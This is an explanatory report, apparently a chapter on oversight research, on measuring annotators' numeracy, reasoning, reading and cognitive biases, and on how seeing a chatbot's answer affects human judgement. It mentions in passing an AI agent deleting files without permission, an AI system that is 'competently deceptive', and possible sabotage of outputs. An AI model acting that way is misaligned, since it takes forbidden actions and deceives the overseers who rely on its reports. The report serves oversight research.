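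These questions are too easy for many educated people, so Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) developed the harder Berlin Numeracy Test, described in *Measuring Risk Literacy*. They gave 28 questions to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, and used software to find a short sequence that would sort people into four groups of equal size. The computer version has four questions, but each person answers only two or three, because the next question depends on whether the last answer was right.

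Everyone starts with the choir question. A town of 1,000 people has a choir of 500, including 100 men, and 300 of the 500 people outside the choir are men. How likely is a man picked at random to be in the choir? There are 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. The test then branches:

- After a wrong answer, the next question is how often a five-sided die will land on an odd number in 50 throws. The answer is 3/5 of 50, or 30. People who get this wrong too go into band 1, the lowest, and people who get it right go into band 2.
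- After a right answer, the next question is about a six-sided die that is twice as likely to land on 6 as on any other single number. The 6 has two chances in seven, so in 70 throws it should come up 20 times. People who get this right go straight into band 4, the highest.
- People who answer the choir question correctly but miss the loaded die get a third question. In a forest, 20% of mushrooms are red, and a fifth of the red ones are poisonous, compared with 5% of the rest. What share of the poisonous mushrooms are red? Red poisonous mushrooms make up 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the forest and other poisonous ones 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, so the answer is 50%. A right answer leads to band 4 and a wrong one to band 3.

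Cokely and colleagues aimed for each question to have a 50% chance of a correct answer. If that were exactly true, 25% of people would land in band 1, 25% in band 2, 12.5% in band 3 and 37.5% in band 4, which people can reach by two routes. Among 2,379 students in 14 countries, the shares were 23%, 28%, 18% and 31%. The researchers attributed the crowded top band partly to the elite universities in the sample, but the branching alone would crowd it. Because a single question about mushrooms can separate band 3 from band 4, a tester should be wary of reading much into the difference.

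The bands also describe educated Berliners rather than annotators. Of 1,612 Mechanical Turk workers, 49% landed in the lowest band. Testers therefore often add the three Schwartz questions, as Recchia and colleagues did. These separate weak test-takers from average ones, while the Berlin questions separate average from strong. When Cokely and colleagues gave both sets to 206 Mechanical Turk workers, the combined scores were evenly spread around the middle. The combined test took under four minutes.

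The evidence that the Berlin test gives stable scores is weak. Scores from two sittings five days apart correlated at 0.91, but only 13 people took part, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. There is better evidence about what the test measures. In the Berlin sample, scores had almost no correlation with motivation, but correlated at 0.51 with the CRT and 0.48 with Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. So the Berlin test partly measures general reasoning. Even after allowing for Raven's scores, it helped predict how well people understood everyday claims about risk.

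One of those claims is from an advertisement that says a toothpaste halves the occurrence of gum inflammation. People choose which extra fact would best show how much a person could benefit. The correct choice is the risk for people who do not use the toothpaste, since halving a tiny risk gives only a tiny benefit. People in the lowest band got 68% of such questions right, and people in the highest got 84%. An annotator comparing two chatbot replies about a medicine needs the same understanding, even if neither reply contains any arithmetic.

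### Syllogisms with believable conclusions

A syllogism is a short argument in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Tests of this bias include some syllogisms with believable conclusions that do not follow from the premises. For example, the argument "All dogs have legs, and German Shepherds have legs, so German Shepherds are dogs" is invalid because things that are not dogs, such as tables, also have legs.

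Recchia and colleagues gave their participants 24 syllogisms, adapted from earlier research, and told them to assume that every premise was true. Sorting the items by validity and believability gives this breakdown:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 15 | 3 |
| Invalid | 3 | 3 |

The uneven numbers make the total score hard to interpret. Someone who ignores the logic and says yes only to believable conclusions gets 18 out of 24, and so does someone who says yes to everything. A tester should therefore expect a score of 75% from people who do no reasoning. The six items in which logic and belief conflict are far more informative. Someone who goes by belief gets none of them right, someone who always says yes gets three, and a careful reasoner gets all six.

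Thomson and Oppenheimer used eight items, all of them conflict items, and got a reliability of 0.88, much higher than for either CRT. However, anyone who notices that every item is a conflict item can get full marks by always answering against common sense. Their students averaged 4.85. Those who had studied syllogisms averaged 5.63 and the others 4.46, so training also matters.

Some test items have false premises. One states that all things that fly have lungs and that airplanes have no lungs, and concludes that airplanes do not fly. The correct answer is that the conclusion follows. An annotator who habitually rejects false statements may answer that it does not, although that habit is useful for checking a chatbot's facts. Good oversight requires judging both whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them, and this kind of test measures only the second.

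### The Lolo puzzle

The Lolo puzzle, based on the video game *The Adventures of Lolo*, requires planning several moves ahead. Recchia and colleagues designed it to be too hard for GPT-4, so that they could also use it to distinguish human participants from AI systems. A character on an 11-by-11 grid must collect five stars and reach a chest. Two medusas kill anything in their row or column unless a block stands in the way. The character can push four blocks, but any block that lands on one of the two sinkholes disappears.

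Participants get 15 possible actions for the character in a jumbled order. They must drag the nine useful ones into a sequence that works and put the six misleading ones below a line. The puzzle is difficult because each block has only one good use. The two upper blocks must shield the row between the medusas, where one star lies, and the two lower blocks must shield the columns that the character crosses to reach the stars at the sides. Pushing an upper block sideways looks sensible because it also protects a column, but it leaves the middle star out of reach.

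A tester can check any answer by playing it out on the grid. Partial credit is harder to assign, because one misplaced action near the start can kill the character even if the rest of the plan is perfect, and a pass or fail on a single puzzle is weak evidence of anyone's ability. Patience, experience with games and careful reading of long instructions also help. The participants had 10 to 15 minutes for the puzzle, several times as long as a numeracy test takes. GPT-4 failed it, but newer AI systems might solve it, so a correct solution in 2026 does not show that a person produced it.

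### Reading

Meta's screening for Llama 2 included a timed reading test, but a score on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing what its questions require. Malaviya and colleagues sorted reading questions by how much of the passage a person has to use. The simplest questions repeat words from the passage, and the answer is next to those words. Harder questions rephrase a sentence, or require the reader to make an inference from it or combine information from several sentences.

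One of their passages, about the Asante Empire, shows the difference. It states that the army conquered Denkyira in 1701, so a reader can find the date by scanning for the name. To say who was king at the time, the reader has to connect that date with the reign of Osei Tutu, which appears in an earlier sentence. Annotators who check long replies need the second skill, because a reply can contradict itself across several paragraphs even when no single sentence looks wrong.

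Malaviya and colleagues' annotators wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about encyclopedia passages of up to 250 words. They were told to write hard questions that nobody could answer from the question alone. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. An AI model that saw the questions but not the passages got 42% right, and one that saw the passages and options but not the questions got 59%. One of the researchers, who could look at each passage for only 30 seconds, got 80%. If these questions were used as a reading test, people who skim, guess well or already know the subject would get good marks.

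The remedy is to try the questions on people who have not had time to read the text properly, and keep the questions they get wrong. Pang, Parrish and colleagues did this for QuALITY, a 2021 set of questions about texts of several thousand words. About half the questions were too hard for people working under a tight time limit. Such questions are good for testing annotators who will judge long documents, but each text takes a good part of an hour to read, so a test with many independent texts takes many hours.

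Vocabulary tests are much quicker. In the Wechsler test that Sirota and colleagues used, people explain 34 words and get up to two points for each. Explaining "panacea" as "remedy for all difficulties" earns two points, "cure" earns one and "panic" earns none. The test measures verbal ability and schooling well, but a person can know every word in a reply and still overlook a contradiction in it.

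General literacy surveys cover a wider range of everyday reading. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, for example, includes tasks from finding one fact in a short text to weighing conflicting information in long ones. The OECD designed it to describe whole populations, and each person answers only some of the questions, so it is better for estimating how a pool of annotators compares with the public than for deciding whom to hire.

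### Credentials, exams and self-ratings

Employers can judge knowledge from a credential, an exam or the person's own word. Credentials are the easiest to check, and they usually reflect years of work that no short test could cover. But they are weak evidence of abilities outside the qualification's core. Cokely and colleagues gave the Berlin numeracy test to 51 American students in their last semester of physician assistant training. Only 16% of the students scored in the lowest band, compared with 49% of Mechanical Turk workers, but the shares in the highest band were almost equal, at 16% and 13%. Medical training had apparently kept out most people with very weak numeracy without ensuring that the rest were strong. A developer that hired these students to check claims about medical risk would still have reason to test their numeracy.

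Subject exams measure current knowledge, and testers can borrow questions that professionals have already checked. Recchia and colleagues took law questions from a guide to the American bar exam and surgery questions from a textbook. They also tested a subject that almost nobody knows, Lojban, which is a constructed language with strict grammar. A program generated valid sentences, the researchers scrambled the words to make invalid ones, and another program confirmed which sentences were valid.

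They cut every question to one right and one wrong option, which makes guessing pay. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, and guessing works with probability g, their accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

Participants got 55% of the questions right before they consulted the chatbot. With two options g is 0.5, so they did about as well as people who know 10% of the answers and guess the rest. On a test with four options, where g is 0.25, 55% would correspond to knowing 40%. The formula is only approximate, since people who partly know a subject can often rule out an option.

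Exams are also limited as tests of annotators because picking the right option from a list is easier than noticing an error in a fluent reply with no alternative to compare it with. A tester could bring an exam question closer to the job by showing candidates a worked answer, sometimes with a mistake in it, and asking them to find any mistake or confirm that there is none.

Self-ratings give some indication of what people know. Recchia and colleagues' participants rated how sure they were before they got any help. When they felt surer than "just guessing", they were right 60% of the time. By the formula above, that is equivalent to knowing one answer in five and guessing the rest. A developer who took their confidence to mean that they knew the answer would therefore have been mistaken on most of these questions.

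People may be better at rating a narrow skill than their general expertise. Cokely and colleagues report that people's ratings of their own numeracy correlate with their scores on an objective numeracy test. General claims of expertise look less reliable, since judges in the 2026 debate study who claimed more expertise were no more accurate. Results from the bat-and-ball problem suggest one reason. People who missed the catch thought the problem was easy, so asking them how well they had done would not have identified them. Self-ratings are still useful for deciding which exam to give someone. For example, only applicants who claim to know contract law would need to answer 20 questions on it.

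## How is susceptibility to cognitive bias measured?

To measure susceptibility to a bias, a tester changes something that should make no difference, such as which of two replies appears on the left, and checks whether the labeler's answers shift in a predictable direction. Asking labelers about their biases reveals little, because a bias seldom feels like a mistake to the person who has it. A single wrong answer is not enough evidence either, because ignorance or a slip could also have caused it.

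### Comparing groups, or comparing one person's answers

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one meets. Researchers measure it with two designs.

In a between-group experiment, researchers give different people different versions of a task and compare the groups' average results. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. One group had to vote after seeing only a document's age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". They then saw the document itself and could change their vote. A control group saw everything at once.

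Eickhoff checked the votes against expert labels. The control group was right 81% of the time. The other group was right 49% of the time at first, about as often as if they had guessed, and 67% of the time after seeing the document. The anchoring effect is the difference between the two groups' final accuracy:

81% − 67% = 14 percentage points.

Accuracy would fall this much if workers kept 44% of their first votes regardless of the document's content and otherwise judged as well as the control group (0.44 × 49% + 0.56 × 81% ≈ 67%). When Eickhoff showed the document first and the useless facts second, accuracy matched the control group's, so voting twice did not by itself reduce accuracy.

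This experiment shows that a pool of workers is prone to anchoring, but it can't score individual workers, because someone in the two-stage group who mislabelled a document might have mislabelled it in the control group too.

A within-person test puts the same person through both conditions. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, asked 157 French students to estimate 12 quantities, such as the number of babies born in France each day. Software multiplied each estimate by a preset number between 0.2 and 1.8 to produce an anchor. The student said whether the true figure was above or below the anchor and then estimated it again. If E1 is the first estimate, A the anchor and E2 the final estimate, the score is

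(E2 − E1) / (A − E1),

which is the share of the distance to the anchor that the person moved. (Berthet's article prints E1 − E2 on top, which would give anchored people negative scores.) A student who first says 2,000, sees an anchor of 3,000 and then says 2,200 scores 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 on that item. The average over all the items is the student's anchoring score, and these students averaged 0.13.

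Part of that 0.13 may be random error, because Berthet discarded item scores below 0 or above 1, about one in eight. A student who revised estimates at random would move away from the anchor about as often as towards it, so their scores should average roughly zero. Discarding the moves away raises that average, which makes the student appear anchored.

### Telling bias from inconsistency

Tests of framing have a similar problem. Framing is the tendency to respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently. *Adult Decision-Making Competence*, a battery of tests for individuals, includes 14 matched pairs of framing questions. One version of a question might describe ground beef as "20% fat" and the other as "80% lean", an example from *The Fatalistic Decision Maker*. The two versions appear in separate sets so that people are less likely to notice the match.

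The usual score is the average absolute difference between a person's two ratings in each pair of questions. Suppose one annotator always rates the risky option two points higher when a question mentions losses, and another rates it two points higher on half the pairs and two points lower on the rest. Both get a framing score of 2, although the second annotator is only erratic. Averaging the signed differences instead gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

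Berthet argued for keeping the signs of the differences between paired answers, because the theory behind framing predicts which way people's answers will shift. Keeping the signs reduced the test's reliability from 0.50 to 0.15 on four pairs of questions. The unsigned score apparently captured something fairly stable about the students, but that may have been how inconsistently they answered rather than how susceptible they were to framing.

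Some psychologists object to all within-person tests because people who see both versions may work out what the test is for and correct themselves. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reply that such tests do not always produce smaller effects and that people often fail to guess the hypothesis. Disguising the similarity between versions still helps. In a second study, Berthet kept the numbers the same but changed the story between versions, for example from a runaway autonomous vehicle to a runaway train. The average framing effect rose from 0.22 to 0.94 points and the signed score's reliability rose from 0.15 to 0.74, although this study also had twice as many pairs and older participants.

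### Biases in real labelling tasks

Eickhoff tested three other biases on the same kind of relevance judgement:

- **Missing information.** Workers called 59% of documents relevant when they could see the age, length and k-Index, but only 44% when the screen listed these as "unknown". None of the three says much about relevance.
- **Decoys.** Workers ranked three documents, of which only one was relevant. They put a particular irrelevant document first 12% of the time when the third document was unlike it, and 35% of the time when the third was a similar but worse one.
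- **Other people's votes.** Showing workers how earlier workers had really voted reduced accuracy from 80% to 76%, because people copied early mistakes.

The decoy result is relevant to preference comparisons with more than two options. If a chatbot drafts four replies and two are nearly identical, labelers may choose the better of those two more often just because the worse one is there.

Eickhoff then collected labels for 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers per pair in each layout. Accuracy was 79% with a plain layout, 71% with decoys, 70% with missing information, 69% with earlier votes shown and 63% with the two-stage procedure. A majority vote over all the labels from the four biased layouts was right 69% of the time, so combining them did not cancel out the biases. The errors also affected systems trained on the labels. On web pages, one search ranker scored 0.22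 on a common measure of ranking quality after training on the two-stage labels, compared with 0.28 for labels from the plain layout and 0.34 for expert labels.

Eickhoff designed these layouts to provoke bias, so the effects are probably larger than in ordinary work. In *The Crowd is Made of People* (2022), Thomas, Kazai and colleagues looked for biases in labels Microsoft had already collected to evaluate its search engine, Bing. The judges who scored web pages had passed a qualifying test, faced regular audits and earned an hourly wage, which gave them little reason to rush.

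Their scores still varied with factors unrelated to the pages. On a 100-point scale, judges' average scores fell as much as 3.8 points below the overall average at night and rose as much as 2.7 above it during the day. As a session went on, scores also rose by about a point an hour, and judges spent less time on each label. These shifts matter because two versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points. If judges scored one version at 3am and the other at noon, the time of day could decide which looked better.

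Judges also showed signs of anchoring. When they called the first page of a session "perfect", they used that label 47% more often than usual for the rest of the session. Some of this may be because generous judges give high marks throughout, without any anchoring. But the chance that a label matched the first one fell steadily until about the tenth label, which a judge's general generosity would not explain, though a passing mood might.

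Position also affected judges' choices. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two copies of a results page, one on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. The green page got 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. For experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, being on the left gave a page an advantage of only about 2%. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) found a similar preference for answers near the top of a list, which grew stronger as the list got longer.

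A developer can stop position from favouring either system by showing each one on the left half the time. To score individual annotators, a tester could show each one 40 pairs of replies twice, some days apart, with the sides swapped. Suppose an annotator picks the left reply both times for 10 pairs and the right reply both times for 4. The annotator was inconsistent on all 14 pairs, and the 10 to 4 split suggests a leaning to the left. But an annotator with no such leaning would still produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so 40 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion about one person.

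### When the layout changes the answer

The way a form groups its questions can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 Twitter posts. Three people labelled each post in each layout.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
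| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per post, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per post, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all posts, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all posts, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators reported the least when both questions were on the same screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their posts twice, they reported more of whichever category came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round. Order had a larger effect in an earlier study by Beck and colleagues. Annotators in that study marked 46.6% of posts as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

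The experiment shows that two teams with equally able annotators can produce different data if their forms are laid out differently, so a developer who compares annotators' scores should make sure they all used the same form. It can't show which layout is most accurate, because these posts have no trusted answers.

### A checklist for task designers

In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) adapted 12 questions from a checklist for business decisions. Someone planning a labelling task can use these questions before collecting any data. To see how widely the questions apply, three of the researchers read 27 papers published at a crowdsourcing conference between 2018 and 2020 and voted on which biases might have affected each one. The last column gives the share of papers in which they could not rule out the bias.

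| Bias | Question about the task | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Do workers gain by giving some labels rather than others? | 30% |
| Affect heuristic | Could liking an item change its label? | 56% |
| Groupthink | Can workers see what other people thought? | 15% |
| Salience | Could something striking but irrelevant sway them? | 93% |
| Confirmation | Do they already have beliefs about the items? | 59% |
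| Availability | Could the items bring stereotypes to mind? | 70% |
| Anchoring | Could an early item or fact become a reference point? | 81% |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant details colour the judgement? | 78% |
| Sunk cost | Do workers know at the start how long the task takes? | 41% |
| Overconfidence | Could workers overestimate their ability to do it? | 56% |
| Disaster neglect | Do they know what happens if they do badly? | 33% |
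| Loss aversion | Do they have reason to fear they won't get paid? | 22% |

A paper counts towards these percentages, such as the 93% for salience, if its description suggests the bias could have occurred, whether or not any worker was biased. The more telling result is that only 8 of the 27 papers discussed even some of the biases that might have affected their data.

The checklist does not include ways to measure each bias, but Draws and colleagues demonstrated one. They asked 109 workers to label the viewpoint of search results about zoos and social networks, from strongly opposing to strongly supporting, and to give their own views. Workers who supported zoos, for example, tended to see more support in the results (a correlation of 0.27). *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) proposes a similar approach for fact-checking, which compares workers' errors with how much they like the speaker and support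 the speaker's goal.

Draws and colleagues then removed the ambiguous search results and hired workers with better records. The correlation with workers' own views disappeared, and agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.21 to 0.79. Because both the items and the workers had changed, it is unclear which change produced these results. Many annotation teams could not remove ambiguous items, because ambiguous outputs are often the ones that most need human judgement.

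### Sensitivity and reluctance

Some annotators miss flaws because they cannot see them, and others because they hesitate to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates these causes using two figures from a test with known answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the annotator reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the annotator wrongly reports.

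The theory assumes that every output gives the annotator some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for flawed outputs but varies in a bell curve for both kinds. The annotator reports a flaw whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means that the annotator is reluctant to report flaws. The formulas are

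d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −1.48 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

The two annotators can tell flawed outputs from sound ones almost equally well, but Annotator 2 needs stronger evidence before reporting a flaw. Annotator 2 would therefore benefit more from an instruction to report doubtful cases than from training in how to spot flaws.

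Accuracy alone hides this difference and can give the wrong person a higher score. Suppose both annotators check 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. Annotator 1 catches 84 flaws and raises 304 false alarms, for an accuracy of 84%. Annotator 2 catches 69 flaws and raises 133 false alarms, for an accuracy of 92%. Someone who never reported a flaw would score 95%.

The measures need a fair number of flawed test items. With only 20, hit rates like these would mean catching about 17 flawed items versus 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

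### Why people miss rare flaws

An annotator who wants to get as many answers right as possible should become more reluctant as flaws become rarer. If a proportion p of outputs are flawed, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

When half the outputs are flawed, this cut-off is 0. When 5% are flawed and d′ is 2, it is about 1.47. An annotator with that cut-off is right 96% of the time but catches only 32% of the flaws, so a skilled annotator who tries hard can still miss two in three. That cut-off is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but in a safety audit a miss is usually far worse.

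Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect, and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied how this effect influences labels. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what share of the images was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average.

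Majority votes made this worse. If each annotator independently has a 40% chance of catching a flaw, a majority of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%. Majority voting helps when the typical annotator is more often right than wrong, which may not be true for rare flaws. Sending an output for review when any of the seven reports a flaw would catch 97% of flaws, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

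Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were gold questions, which came with feedback and decided the prizes. For every user, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. The share among the gold questions was also 20% for some users, but 50% for others.

Users whose gold questions were 20% cancerous missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unmarked images. Users with balanced gold questions missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The unmarked images were equally likely to be cancerous in both groups, so feedback had changed how willing people were to report a cancerous cell.

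Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which allowed the researchers to correct the answers afterwards. If p is the stated probability, the corrected probability f comes from

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where α and β are the values that best fit the answers to the gold questions. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a 30% chance of cancer becomes 54%, which turns a miss into a catch. Correcting each person's answers separately backfired in the group with 20% gold questions, whose miss rate rose to 58%. This is less odd than it sounds. When cancer is uncommon, a well-calibrated but unsure person will put many cancerous cells below 50%. When the researchers went on to average nine people's corrected answers and then corrected the average, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%. A simple count of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28%.

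An image classifier trained on those yes-or-no votes missed 24% of the cancerous cells, so it had learned most of the annotators' reluctance.

These results come from one kind of image, and a 20% rate is higher than the rate of sabotage an auditor might expect. They still point to a problem with gold questions. If half the gold questions contain flaws but only 1% of real outputs do, annotators will probably catch a larger share of the flaws in the gold questions than on the job. If only 1% of gold questions contain flaws, annotators will learn to expect none. Epping and colleagues suggest using two sets, a balanced one for feedback and another that matches the real work for measuring performance.

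### Test batteries that score individuals

Psychologists have combined within-person tests into batteries, most of them aimed at decision-making in general.

The Adult Decision-Making Competence test, which Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007, has six parts. Three measure well-known biases: framing, overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. The others measure how well people judge risks consistently, follow decision rules and recognise social norms. Berthet reports an internal consistency of 0.54 to 0.77, depending on the part, and a correlation of about 0.5 between scores from two sittings.

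That second figure is low for a hiring test. If scores follow a bell curve and two sittings correlate at 0.5, a third of the people who score in the top half the first time will score in the bottom half the next time.

The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, by Stanovich, West and Toplak, has 20 subtests, takes about three hours and gives an overall "Rationality Quotient". According to Berthet and de Gardelle, the reliability of its subtests ranges from 0.48 for anchoring to 0.97 for preferring small rewards now over large ones later. The Assessment of Biases in Cognition, by Gertner and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE, uses several kinds of task for each bias. Berthet reports that its scales were acceptably consistent except the one for confirmation bias, which oversight researchers would particularly want to measure.

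Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed 108 studies and found tasks that could score individuals on 41 biases. Seventy-eight of the studies used several items per bias, which makes it possible to calculate internal consistency, but only 14 of those reported it. The table gives their figures for some biases that could affect annotators.

| Bias | Internal consistency | Correlation between two sittings |
|---|---|---|
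| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Framing | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.58 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 to 0.94 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| Belief bias in syllogisms | −0.15 to 0.82 | None reported |
| Confirmation bias in choosing interview questions | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Outcome bias | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Sunk cost fallacy | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.61 |

The wide ranges show that the reliability of a bias measure depends heavily on its items. For example, Berthet first measured overconfidence by subtracting students' accuracy on 25 general knowledge questions from their average confidence, and got a reliability of 0.36. Their confidence was fairly consistent across the questions but their accuracy was not. Using reasoning puzzles instead raised the reliability to 0.81. New items did not improve the sunk cost test, whose reliability fell from 0.35 with the first five items to 0.08 with five new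 ones.

Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, has some of the best figures in the table and is relevant to audits. An auditor who reads that an AI agent deleted files without permission should object even if nobody needed the files. Berthet's test includes bad decisions that turned out well, such as going to a party two days before an exam and passing, and sensible decisions that turned out badly. The score is the average rating of the bad decisions minus the average rating of the sensible ones. A fair judge should rate the bad decisions lower and score below zero, so even a score of zero suggests some bias. The students averaged 0.11.

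For myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's own opinions, Berthet and de Gardelle found no reliability figures at all.

### One susceptibility or many?

Most of the evidence suggests that people don't have one general susceptibility to bias, so a single short test probably can't pick out resistant annotators for every job. In Berthet's first study, the highest correlation between any two of the eight biases was 0.22.

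Low reliability could explain some of that. The correlation of 0.22 was between anchoring and hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew the answer all along. The two tests had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.45, so the correlation without noise would be around 0.22 / √(0.68 × 0.45) = 0.40. But Berthet's second study used more reliable tests of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias (0.74 to 0.85), and the three correlations were 0.06, 0.08 and −0.10. With 104 participants, these results rule out a strong common cause, though they still allow modest correlations of up to about 0.25.

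Adding up many biases does not produce a good general score either. For *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (2015), Aczel, Bago and colleagues wrote two versions of a questionnaire with one item for each of 13 biases and collected answers from 1,279 people. According to Berthet, the reliability of the total score was 0.37 for one version and 0.23 for the other. The biases also clustered differently in the two versions, although both were supposed to measure the same things.

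Some researchers do find a general factor. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues argued that one underlies their battery of tests. Erceg and colleagues found a weak one in 2022, but numeracy and a willingness to consider opposing views explained most of it. Also in 2022, Berthet and colleagues added four bias tasks to the six parts of Adult Decision-Making Competence, and the evidence for a general factor disappeared. Whether a general factor appears seems to depend on which tasks researchers include, and no study has covered more than a small share of the known biases. If Erceg and colleagues are right, a numeracy test lasting a few minutes would capture much of any general factor.

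A developer would therefore do better to test for the biases that a particular job invites, such as a preference for the left-hand reply in comparisons or reluctance to report rare flaws in audits. The test items should also resemble the work, because the same bias can have different effects in different tasks. At Bing, judges' later labels drifted towards their first. Thomas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Scholer and colleagues that found the opposite effect, in which people who had started with 20 high-quality documents marked later ones more harshly. A person's score on an anchoring question about the French birth rate may not predict either effect.

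## What happens to judgement when the annotator sees the AI's answer?

Annotators often see an AI system's answer before they give their own, for example when they check a label that a model has suggested or decide whether a chatbot's reply is true. An annotator who always accepts the AI's answer adds nothing to it. Several experiments have measured how strongly seeing the answer influences people. In most of them, it helped people when the AI was right, but helped little or made their judgements worse when the AI was wrong.

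### Consulting a chatbot that is usually right

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, they gave an answer and a confidence level, questioned a chatbot (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) for a median of about seven minutes, and then answered again. The researchers had tested the chatbot on every question beforehand and arranged the sets so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that it was right most of the time, but not on which questions.

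The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, which is significantly higher (p = 0.007). A developer would have got more accurate labels by copying the chatbot's answers.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the chatbot, one for each option, because earlier research had found that considering the opposite view reduces confirmation bias. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the chatbot got wrong, those who had read the arguments did clearly better (p < 0.001), without a comparable loss on the questions it got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

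The people who had not read the arguments had better Brier scores, 0.33 against 0.38. They trusted the chatbot more, and it was usually right. Deferring to an AI can therefore improve scores on a measure of calibration too.

The researchers also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no difference to their accuracy or confidence. This is weak evidence about whether pay helps, because the bonus did not reward correct answers. Participants could earn it only if their way of questioning the chatbot raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points when GPT-3.5 imitated it on 72 other questions. They could hardly have known how to achieve that, and nobody earned the bonus. The participant who came closest had long conversations that, when imitated, brought accuracy to 84.9%, probably because they gave the model more chances to reconsider.

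### Why overall accuracy hides deference

If the AI is right on a proportion m of the questions, and a person's accuracy is q₁ on those questions and q₀ on the rest, the person's overall accuracy is

m × q₁ + (1 − m) × q₀.

An annotator who copies every one of the AI's answers has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and so scores m. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, the annotator scores 75% without reading the questions.

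In the first experiment, each of the 192 participants had one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly, so q₀ was 72/192, or 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so q₁ must have been about 82%. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, where human judgement mattered most, participants did worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

The 37.5% figure overstates how often participants caught the chatbot's errors themselves. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant may have just followed it. Four people seem to have chosen the right option by mistake. In 40 cases, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the chatbot told them, or both, which means they caught 21% of its errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably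 fail against a system that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

Three invented annotators show how much a single accuracy figure can conceal.

| Annotator | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 75% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 100% | 0% | 75% | 95% |
| Usually follows the AI | 90% | 30% | 75% | 87% |
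| Ignores the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All three annotators get the same score with the weaker AI, but with the stronger one, the annotator who copies the AI's answers scores highest and the one who catches the most errors scores lowest. The better AI systems become, the more an overall score rewards agreeing with them. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong.

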